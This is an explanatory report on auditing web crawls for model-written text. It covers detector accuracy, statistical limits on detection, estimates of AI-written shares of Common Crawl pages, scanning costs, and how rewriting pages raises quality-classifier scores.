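Two tests from outside the detector companies broadly support the good results for commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, matched 1,992 human passages, from product reviews to novels, with texts from four models. Pangram flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI texts for any combination of genre and model. GPTZero, which relies on perplexity and on how much it varies within a text, flagged at most 2.4% and missed at most 7%. These figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose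 each detector's best threshold for each genre using the same passages they tested it on.

They also tested an open detector trained on GPT-2 output, like those in the 2020 Google study. It flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, and missed up to 51% of the AI ones, so a detector for one generation of models can be nearly useless for a later one.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors and predated ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, half in response to a plain request and half in imitation of a particular author.

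| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

All three detectors missed imitations of scientific writing most often, at rates between 24% and 29%. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, because a model had written every passage in full. Counting it as a detection would reduce Pangram's miss rate across all the imitations from 10% to 6%.

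A detector that makes no errors in a test can still make them on other pages. If it flags none of 495 human passages, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence. If it flags none of 9,687, the upper limit is about 0.03%. Even at that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300,000 of a billion human pages.

Much real model-written text also comes from narrower tasks than "write an article about this". In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had models do tasks that Wikipedia editors use them for, such as continuing a paragraph, summarising an article or making a biased sentence neutral. The output resembles human writing more closely because the model works from human material. Accuracy was lower than on generic articles, by up to 10% for classifiers trained on the task, 20% for ready-made detectors and 32% for methods that need no training,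 such as Binoculars. Classifiers trained on generic text did not work well on these tasks, although classifiers trained on the tasks still worked on generic text.

### Results on crawled pages

Measuring a false-positive rate on web pages requires pages that a person certainly wrote. Visokay and colleagues used 30 crawls from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, and counted every page the detector flagged as an error. This slightly overstates the error rate if a few of those pages were machine-written. The big advantage of using old pages is that they contain the same menus, templates and broken layouts as new ones.

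With its threshold set to flag 1% of human benchmark text, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages (those where Common Crawl had detected English and another language). The table compares the model with Binoculars. All rows except the last are for English-only pages.

| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
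| All English-only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| .com addresses | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu addresses | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Most central sites in the link network | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Bilingual | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The pages that the open Pangram model wrongly flags cluster within sites, which suggests that both page templates and prose affect its output. A "bilingual" page may be an English article with a menu in another language.

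Differences in a detector's error rates between kinds of page matter for an audit, because a quality filter favours some kinds over others. Suppose the filter scores university pages higher than commercial ones. The open Pangram model wrongly flags commercial pages more than twice as often as university pages, so the filter will reject many of the human pages that Pangram mistakes for model-written ones. The filter will then seem to reject model-written text at a higher rate than it does. Binoculars wrongly flags university pages more often, so it would have the opposite effect. An auditor should therefore compare pages of the same kind, or at least correct for the detector's error rates on each kind separately.

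A better detector can avoid most of this model's errors. Visokay and colleagues also ran the commercial Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,100 of the old pages, in all languages. Pangram flagged 2 pages and the open model flagged 1,593, and no page was flagged by both.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a large set of recent web pages with known authors. On RAID, a benchmark of English text mostly from 2023-era models, the open Pangram model caught 72.0% of the machine texts and Binoculars caught 72.7%. On essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, the open Pangram model flagged 94% and Binoculars only 34%. But the Pangram models also flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which a model had written less than a quarter of the text.

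Some benchmarks overlap with a detector's training data, which makes the detector look better than it is. The open Pangram model got nearly perfect results on test texts from the same collection as its training texts. Visokay and colleagues left those texts out because including them would have raised the model's estimated sensitivity to fully AI-written English text from about 73% to 90%.

The open Pangram model caught only 36.3% of machine-written benchmark texts in languages other than English, and Binoculars caught 15.1%. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts, so most of them were detectable. These figures combine languages with widely different detection rates, and more than half of the non-English pages in the crawl sample were in languages that the tests did not cover.

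In Ozaman's tests on Kazakh, five public detectors trained on English flagged up to 81.4% of human passages. When Ozaman set their thresholds to flag about 1% of human text, none caught more than 1.3% of machine text, barely better than flagging at random. The best version of Binoculars caught half of the machine text from four widely used models, but a version built on a different pair of models did no better than chance. A detector that Ozaman built for Kazakh caught 85.2% of text from the models whose output it was trained on and 61.3% from models made in Kazakhstan, while flagging 0.9% of human text.

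The human passages in that study had problems too. Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a fresh sample of 52 after cleaning and found only 33 valid. Others broke off partway or read like machine translation. In a language with little good web text, "human" reference pages need checking before anyone uses them to measure errors.

Even in English, a good benchmark result may not carry over to web pages. In recent crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that the open Pangram model flagged. Visokay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the benchmark results and web pages together. Its parameters imply that on recent English pages Binoculars catches less than 20% of model-written text, and the open Pangram model more than 90%. The estimate for Pangram is much higher than its 72% on RAID, perhaps because so much RAID text comes from older generators. But the estimate depends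 on the statistical model's assumptions, and no one can check it directly without labelled pages.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives but may also discard many correct flags. The false positives of the open Pangram model and Binoculars are almost unrelated, and only 0.3% of the old English and bilingual pages were flagged by both. On RAID, both flagged 58% of the machine text, which would be a reasonable trade for fewer false positives. On the recent web, requiring agreement would discard around nine in ten of the open Pangram model's flags, and most of those may be correct.

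An auditor can repeat the false-positive test with a different corpus. The old pages should go through the same text extraction and basic rules as the new ones, because leftover menus can cause a detector to flag a page. If the true rate is 4.5%, a random sample of 10,000 pages measures it to within about 0.4 percentage points. The sample should draw on many sites, since wrong flags cluster within sites and a few large sites could distort the result.

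A frontier model might do too well on this test by using dates in the text as clues to authorship. Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026. For Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, this changed at most four verdicts on the prose, no more than rerunning the same prompt did.

A detector may also penalise certain human writers. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but one with a low overall false-positive rate can still have a high rate for a small group.

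### Is there a limit to detection?

If models wrote exactly as people do, no detector could work. Sadasivan and colleagues made this precise in 2023 using total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that the model's next text is in the set and the probability that a person's is. It is 0 if the model and the person write every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never write the same text.

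Every detector with a fixed threshold defines such a set, namely the texts that it flags. Its sensitivity is the model's probability of producing a text in the set, and its false-positive rate is the person's. Therefore

sensitivity − false-positive rate ≤ TV

Sadasivan and colleagues expressed the limit in terms of AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. At a false-positive rate of f, the sensitivity can be at most f + TV, and never more than 1. Adding this up over all values of f from 0 to 1 gives

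AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The best possible detector reaches 0.595 if TV is 0.1 and 0.875 if TV is 0.5.

The formula doesn't give the size of TV for real models, but detector results can be used to calculate a minimum. Carbon's sensitivity of 97.3% and false-positive rate of 0.01% imply a TV of at least 0.97 between the fully AI-written and human texts in that comparison, so the theoretical limit doesn't yet prevent accurate detection there. The limit matters much more for lightly edited text. If a model changes 2% of the words in human articles, the edited articles may be so similar to ordinary ones that no detector could separate them reliably.

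Chakraborty and colleagues replied, also in 2023, that detection remains possible for any TV above zero, provided that the detector sees enough texts from the same source. Take the set of texts that gives the largest difference, and count how many of the source's n texts fall into it. As n grows, the count for a model and the count for a person overlap less and less. With a cut-off halfway between the two expected counts, a standard probability bound gives

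false-positive rate + share of models missed ≤ 2 × e^(−n × TV²/2)

For a TV of 0.1, about 600 texts are enough to bring the sum of the two error rates below 10%. This could work for a large site written entirely by a model, but it is less useful for most of the web. In the least central 99% of domains, the median domain has only 9 to 28 pages in a crawl, according to Visokay and colleagues. With 20 pages, the same guarantee needs a TV of about 0.55. The guarantee is also for independent texts by a single author, but many sites mix human and model-written pages or reuse passages.

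### How much is left after removing flagged pages

An auditor who has a detector might be tempted to use it as the filter and delete every flagged page. The formula for the model-written share after filtering applies here too. The filter keeps the model-written pages that the detector misses and the human pages that it doesn't flag, so the pass-rate ratio is

r = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate)

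With a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, r is 0.28/0.955, or 0.29. If models wrote 250 of every 1,000 pages, the detector misses 70 of those and keeps 716 of the 750 human pages, so the model-written share falls from 25% to about 9%. If models wrote 750, it misses 210 and keeps 239 of the 250 human pages, so the share falls only to about 47%. The detector removes 72% of the model-written pages in both cases, but the second case has far fewer human pages to dilute the ones it misses.

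The next table repeats the calculation with other error rates. For bilingual pages it uses the English sensitivity, and for non-English pages it uses the 1% false-positive rate that Visokay and colleagues used to set the threshold.

| Detector and text | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share left from 25% | Share left from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram, English-only pages | 72% | 4.5% | 8.9% | 46.8% |
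| Open Pangram, bilingual pages | 72% | 28.5% | 11.5% | 54.0% |
| Open Pangram, non-English pages | 36.3% | 1% | 17.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, prepared texts | 97.3% | 0.01% | 0.9% | 7.5% |

If the open Pangram model's sensitivity on recent English pages is about 93%, as the statistical model suggests, the shares in the first row fall to 2.4% and 18%. The uncertainty about sensitivity therefore affects the result more than the false-positive rate does.

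In the bilingual row, false positives remove more than a quarter of all human pages from the corpus. The filter also misses some kinds of model-written text more often than others. In the tests above, detectors did worse on edited text, on most other languages and on text that closely followed human material, so these kinds will make up a larger share of the model-written text that remains.

### What it costs to scan a crawl

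The average crawl from 2019 to 2026 has 1.59 billion pages with at least 500 characters of usable text. Visokay and colleagues ran the open Pangram model at 30.1 texts a second and Binoculars at 10.6, so one pass over such a crawl would take about 14,700 machine-hours with Pangram and 41,700 with Binoculars. They don't name the graphics processor they used, so any cost estimate is rough. At an assumed $2 an hour, one pass with the open Pangram model would cost about $29,000.

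Even the open detector is slow compared with a quality classifier. Hugging Face's 6,000-hour scoring run covered 96 crawls, while the open detector needs more than 12,000 hours for a single crawl.

Frontier models and commercial detectors cost far more. The prices below come from Desai and colleagues, whose documents averaged 751 words.

| Detector | Price per 1,000 documents | Price for 1.59 billion pages |
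|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about $2.40 | about $4 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, batch price | $12.52 | about $20 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, standard price | $27 | about $43 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $92.76 | about $150 million |
| Pangram 4.1 | $376 | about $600 million |

The Pangram figure is its standard price of $0.05 per 100 words multiplied by the average page length. If a crawl's pages were half as long, the figure would fall to about $300 million. A customer with over a billion pages could presumably negotiate a discount too. Shorter pages would save less with the prompted models, because the instructions and the written explanation cost money however long the page is.

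A cheaper plan is to run the open model on everything and send only the flagged pages to a better detector. With the error rates from the first example and a model-written share of 25%, the open model flags about 340 million pages, and GPT-6.1 Sol could check them for about $9 million at the standard price. This should remove most of the false positives, since Pangram 4 rejected all 1,593 of the open model's wrong flags. The second detector can't recover pages the open model missed.

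A random sample is enough to estimate the share of model-written text or a filter's pass rates, so an audit doesn't need to scan the whole crawl. At the prices above, checking 20,000 pages would cost about $540 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $7,500 with Pangram 4.1.

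## Measure how much model-written text the crawl contains

A detector flags some human-written pages and misses some model-written ones, so the share of pages it flags can differ from the share that models wrote. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them.

### From flag rate to prevalence

If p is the prevalence, the flags come partly from model-written pages and partly from human ones:

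flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

p = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5% flags 270 pages in a sample of 1,000. The correction gives (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 33.1%, so models wrote about 331 of the pages. The detector caught 240 of these and missed 91, and it also flagged 30 of the 669 human-written pages.

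The estimated prevalence depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 93%, the same 270 flags would mean a prevalence of only 25%. The false-positive rate matters more when there is little model-written text. If the detector flags 50 pages in 1,000, the estimate is 0.7% with a false-positive rate of 4.5%, but zero with a rate of 5%.

If a detector flags 27% of 10,000 sampled pages, the sampling error in the corrected estimate is about 1.3 percentage points either way. The estimate also differs by eight points depending on whether the detector's sensitivity is 72.5% or 93%, and checking more pages doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

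The error rates must also come from the same kind of page as the sample. The open Pangram model wrongly flags 28.5% of old bilingual pages, so 270 flags among 1,000 bilingual pages would be fewer than the 285 expected from human text alone. Using the English-only rate for these pages would make a sample with no model-written text seem to be a third model-written.

### Counting across 71 crawls

Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough of the recent counts, using all 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. They sampled domains by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those domains are, and divided the ranking into six tiers. The top tier has about 900 domains in a crawl, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, while the bottom tier has 90% of all domains.

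A simple random sample would contain few pages from the top tier, so the researchers took every domain in that tier and a random selection from the other five, aiming for 20,000 domains per crawl. They then drew random pages from each domain, which gave them 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or roughly 80 English words. In the archive, 58% of pages meet that minimum.

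They then grouped the pages by language, length, link tier and domain ending. For each group, their statistical model serves much the same purpose as the Rogan-Gladen correction but estimates the prevalence and the error rates together. The 30 control crawls from before 2022 provide the false-positive rate for each kind of page, and benchmarks provide starting estimates of sensitivity. Finally, the researchers weighted each group by its number of pages in the crawl to undo the oversampling of central domains.

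An estimated 23.6% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The 95% credible interval was 22.9% to 24.4%, meaning the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

The interval is narrow because it leaves out most of the uncertainty about the assumptions. A rise in flags after 2021 can mean more model-written text or more mistakes on human text, and it is hard to tell which without labelled recent pages. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' error rates shifted once after 2021 and then stayed the same. Every version of their model with that assumption and a changing prevalence gave an estimate between 22.3% and 24.2% for August 2026. A version with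 no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse.

A small trial allowed the false-positive rate to drift from crawl to crawl. The final estimate then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift was allowed, and the data could not distinguish this version from the single-shift version. The 24% figure is therefore a good central estimate, but it could be wrong by much more than one percentage point.

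### Where the model-written pages are

The overall figure hides large differences between kinds of page. The table gives the estimates for August 2026.

| Kind of page | Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most linked domains (top tier) | 11.6% |
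| Least linked domains (bottom tier) | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| 150 to 299 words | 16.7% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

Some of these differences overlap because .com sites are more often in English than other sites. Visokay and colleagues therefore also compared the domain endings as if each had the same mix of languages, lengths and link tiers, which narrowed the gap between .com and .gov from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. The adjusted gap relies partly on the model's predictions, because many combinations of language, length and link tier do not occur on .gov sites.

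The two least linked tiers contain 99% of domains and about 70% of pages, and they account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. Most sites in these tiers belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

The estimate for pages without English is the least certain. It ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across the versions of the model with a single shift, while the English-only estimate stays between 32.2% and 33.6%. Only one detector scored the pages without English, and its sensitivity on them was estimated using text from older generators in a few languages.

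For an English pretraining corpus, 33% is a better starting value than 24%. At 33%, model-written pages become the majority after filtering if they pass the filter at more than about 2.0 times the rate of other pages (0.672/0.328), compared with about 3.2 times at 24%.

Models probably also wrote a larger share of the training text than of the pages, because longer pages are more often model-written. Suppose the three length groups average 100, 220 and 900 words, and model-written pages are as long as human ones within each group. Then the 23.6% of pages that are model-written would contain about 28% of the words. The true difference could be smaller, because detectors do worse on short texts, while Visokay and colleagues assumed that they catch model-written text equally well at every length.

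### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

The US-based Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls. It flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026 as model-written. A month later, Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages, although both teams used Common Crawl and the open Pangram model.

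Much of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, while the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* sets no minimum length. In the archive as a whole, 58% of pages meet the 500-character minimum. If the same share of English pages do, and the detector flags none of the shorter ones, a prevalence of 32.8% among the longer pages becomes 19% among all English pages. If "English" also covers bilingual pages, it becomes about 16%.

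The two studies also ran the detector on different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first, but Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which include clutter such as menus. A chatbot's article probably looks less like machine text when it is surrounded by several screens of menu entries.

Pew also used a different threshold, counting a page as AI-written or AI-edited if it scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It chose this value to match the results of the commercial Pangram 3.3. At this threshold, the open model flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in Visokay and colleagues' setup. A threshold that flags fewer human-written pages usually catches fewer model-written ones too.

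Finally, Pew Research Center reported the share of flagged pages without correcting it for detector errors, but the correction is small. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the Rogan-Gladen correction raises a flagged share of 10% only to 12.6%. Missed pages could explain the gap only if the sensitivity were much lower.

Visokay and colleagues estimated that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if they skipped text extraction and the length test. They wrote that this range brackets Pew's 10%, but its low end is three points higher. The choice of pages and text therefore explains most of the difference, and the threshold may explain the rest.

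Visokay and colleagues' figure is more useful for auditing pretraining data, because developers also extract the main text and discard very short pages before running the classifier. Pew's figure better describes the raw crawl.

Pew's results ease the doubt about false positives. The researchers also ran 62,370 pages from seven crawls through Pangram 3.3. It flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, and its totals then rose much like the open model's. If the rise came mainly from the open model mislabeling more human text, a detector with far fewer false positives should not have shown it too. The check is not fully independent, because the same company makes both detectors.

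The two detectors classified 96% of pages the same way, but they would have matched on about 90% if each had flagged 5% of pages at random. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.61. The totals are therefore more reliable than the classifications of single pages.

Both teams found the same pattern across domain endings. In the first half of 2026, Pew flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

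### New pages contain more of it

A crawl mixes new pages with ones that have been online for decades, so its share of model-written text lags behind the share in what people are publishing now. For July 2026, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of pages overall as model-written, but 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. However, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and these are not a random sample.

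Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, did not need such dates because they sampled web addresses by when the Internet Archive first saved them. They drew 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025, took the longest paragraph from each English page, provided it had at least 100 words, and ran it through the detector Pangram 3. By mid-2025, Pangram classed about 35% of newly archived pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that only about 16% of all English-only pages were model-written in January 2025, so AI text was much more common on new pages than in the crawl as a whole.

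They also tested whether the web's content was changing as model-written text spread. They converted each page into an embedding and measured how similar pairs of pages were, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Average similarity was 0.070 among pages with AI text, about a third higher than the 0.053 among the others. Pages were also more similar overall in months with more AI text, with a correlation of 0.47. Pages with AI text were more positive in tone, with an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70 against 0.34 for the others.

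This is some evidence that text on the real web is narrowing in a way that a filter scoring one page at a time can't detect. But it doesn't show that models caused the narrowing. If people use chatbots mainly for marketing, their pages will resemble each other partly because they are about similar things. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in the variety of writing styles.

They also found no significant link between AI text and factual errors. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and people checked them against reliable sources. The correlation between the monthly share of AI text and the monthly error rate was −0.19, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong 27% of the time.

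This was a weak test. Fifty people checked five pages each, so it covered at most 250 pages, or seven or eight a month. With 33 monthly values, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be significant. The test also compared months rather than comparing model-written pages with human-written ones. It doesn't support the fear that the web is filling with errors, but it can't rule out that model-written pages have more of them.

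The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite ran each one through the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks and averaged the results. The share of new articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two years. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

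Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT. They missed at most 2% of the test articles that Graphite generated with three models, averaged across those models. With error rates this low, the Rogan-Gladen correction lowers the estimated share of AI articles only from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite tested only unedited model output, not drafts that a person had revised. If the detectors caught only 85% of the AI articles that people publish, the true share would be about 58%.

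Graphite also included only pages with code that tells search engines the page is an article. Sites that want search traffic are more likely to include this code, and they may also publish the most AI text. This could explain why Graphite's figure is well above that of Dolezal and colleagues, even though the latter also counted AI-assisted pages.

| Researchers | Pages | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
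| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | Early 2026 | 50% |

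Every count here uses at least one Pangram Labs detector, so a weakness common to the company's detectors would affect every row. Graphite found a similar trend with the other two companies' detectors, which makes a large shared error less likely.

None of the counts was designed to measure machine translation, which was adding text to the web long before ChatGPT. Thompson and colleagues studied it in 2024. Visokay and colleagues treated nearly all text from before 2022 as human, so their estimate counts older machine translations as human text. The 24% therefore understates how much machine-produced text a crawl contains.

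### Does model-written text dominate the web?

Model-written text makes up less than half of the crawl, and less than half of its English pages. It may have reached half of new English articles, but those are only part of what a crawler collects. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports that Europol, the European police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The counts of text are far below 90%, though Europol's estimate covered more than text.

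Model-written text is also less common where people are most likely to look. Axios reports that in another Graphite analysis, humans wrote 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search. The 11.6% figure for the most linked domains fits with this.

Across all pages, the prevalence of model-written text was 23.6% in August 2026 and had been rising by 8.1 points a year, which would take it past 50% in late 2029. Among English-only pages, it was 32.8% and had been rising by 10.8 points a year, which would take it past 50% in early 2028. Both dates are extrapolations that assume constant growth. At the slower rate of 2023 and 2024, prevalence across all pages would not pass 50% until 2032.

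There is also a reason to expect the line to bend. Suppose that each year new pages replace a fraction a of the crawl, and that models write a share q of the new pages. Then

next year's prevalence = (1 − a) × p + a × q

If p is 24%, a is 30% and q stays at 50%, prevalence rises to 32% after one year, 37% after two and 41% after three. It keeps rising, but more slowly each year, and never passes 50%.

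This explains how Graphite could find a plateau in new articles while the model-written share of the crawl was still rising. The values of a and q are only illustrative, and articles are not typical of all pages. Model-written text would become a majority of the crawl only if models wrote more than half of the new pages or people used them to rewrite enough of the old ones.

### Selecting pages by date or host

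Since model-written text is unevenly spread, a developer could avoid much of it without judging each page. The simplest way is to use only old crawls, as DCLM did with its cut-off at the end of 2022. If the 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 are of average size, they contain roughly 48 billion pages with enough text, although many are duplicates.

The amount of recent human writing lost grows every year. If the prevalence of model-written text is 24%, an average crawl still has about 1.2 billion human-written pages. Some are old pages that earlier crawls also captured, but the rest include all the human writing about recent events, software and research.

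Using publication dates within a new crawl works less well. Keeping only pages dated before ChatGPT's launch would discard the 85% to 90% of pages that have no date. Removing only pages dated after the launch would leave undated model-written pages in the corpus. Going by Pew's raw figures, about 65% of the pages removed this way would also be ones that the detector classifies as human-written. Dates can also mislead, because a site owner may have had a chatbot rewrite an old page without changing its date.

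Selecting by link rank keeps more recent text but removes little of the model-written part. Judging by the growth that Visokay and colleagues report, keeping only the four most linked tiers would reduce the model-written share from 24% to roughly 18% and discard 70% of the pages. Restricting the corpus to .edu and .gov would reduce the share to about 6%, but would leave a small corpus of mostly institutional writing.

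A more precise approach is to check a few pages from each host (website address) before deciding how many of its pages to take. Ostendorff tested this for quality scores. In a sample of 3 million pages from an early 2024 crawl, differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in ten classifiers' scores. Scores from three pages predicted the quality of a host's remaining pages moderately well, with a correlation of 0.53.

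Ostendorff then simulated a crawler that samples three pages from each host and fetches more from the hosts that score well. With a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as a crawler that went equally deep on every host. With larger budgets, the advantage fell to 1.7 times. This doesn't show that the method would reduce model-written text, because the crawler would fetch more chatbot prose if the classifier scored it highly.

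A developer could replace the quality classifier with a detector of model-written text, check three pages per host, and drop the host if the detector flags at least two. With a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, this would remove 81% of hosts that are entirely model-written and only 0.6% of those that are entirely human-written. These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent, but a detector that reacts to a site's template may wrongly flag all three pages. Many hosts also mix human and model-written text, such as a shop with hand-written product pages and a blog written by a chatbot, and dropping such a host removes the human-written pages too.

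Selecting pages by host also changes which parts of the web a corpus represents. When Ostendorff simulated crawling the best-connected hosts first, with a budget of 10% of the pages, the result covered 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .se), compared with 422 for a random order. It collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as the random order, depending on the classifier. Favouring high-scoring hosts can similarly reduce the share of languages, regions and kinds of writing that the classifier scores poorly. The Swedish rabbit breeder's site is in one of the least linked tiers, so a rule based on links would remove it even if the breeder wrote all the text.

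## Score matched human and model-written texts with the quality classifier

To work out how much model-written text will remain after filtering, an auditor needs the filter's pass-rate ratio as well as an estimate of how much of the crawl is model-written. Comparing the scores of unmatched human and model-written pages would mix the effects of writing and topic. A matched test avoids this by having a model rewrite a human page with the same content, then scoring both versions with the classifier.

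### Rewriting 100,000 pages in Wikipedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz came closest to running this test. They took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, an open language model, rewrite each one as a Wikipedia article. Their prompt told the model to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia pretraining dataset. The last column of the table gives the share of documents that originally scored 2 or lower but reached the cut-off of 3 after rewriting.

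| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports a FineWeb-Edu figure of about 7%. Agreement among the three classifiers is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three are built on the same embedding model.

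In one document, a tea reviewer fishes the chocolate chips out of the filter, drops them into the cup, and steeps the tea three times. The rewritten version describes the same steps in the third person ("a user recently prepared a cup of tea"). Rewriting raised the review's FineWeb-Edu score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to the cut-off of 3, so the rewritten review would enter the corpus. The score for a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still below the cut-off. The score for a classroom exercise on binary code barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

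Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb into 26 domains, sampled 20,000 documents from each, and repeated the test with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The average score rose in every domain. In "Books and Literature", about three quarters of the rewritten documents scored close to or above the median original.

Another test compared human ratings with the kind of grades that such classifiers learn to imitate. Three master's students rated each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu grading instructions, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct graded the same documents. The students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average, which suggests that part of the problem comes from the grades rather than from the small classifier trained on them.

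The 0.77 doesn't apply to ordinary pages, though. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sampled from the documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then balanced the sample so that each Llama grade was equally common. High grades are rare on the web, so this sample contains far more of them than a crawl does. The students may also just have given lower scores to any kind of text.

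### From a higher average to a pass-rate ratio

The filter keeps only texts in the upper tail of the scores, so even a rise of 0.30 on a five-point scale makes a large difference to how many pass. The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of the pass-rate ratio.

Scores are rounded, so the usual cut-off of 3 keeps texts with a raw score of at least 2.5. These make up 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens. A cut-off of 2 keeps 36%, or 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another filtered version of FineWeb.

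Suppose the raw scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.19. For 8.7% of them to be above 2.5, the standard deviation has to be about 0.96:

1.19 + 1.36 × 0.96 ≈ 2.5

where 1.36 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 8.7% of a bell curve above it. The same curve puts 37% of scores above 1.5, close to the 36% that a cut-off of 2 really keeps. Moving the whole curve up by 0.30 then gives the pass rates for the rewritten pages.

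| Cut-off | Originals kept | Rewrites kept | Pass-rate ratio | Model-written share after filtering, from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 50% | 1.3 | 31% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 14.7% | 1.7 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.2 | 43% |

The curve predicts that rewriting adds 6.0 percentage points to the pass rate at a cut-off of 3 and 1.0 point at 4. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reported about 6% and 1%, so the approximation seems reasonable.

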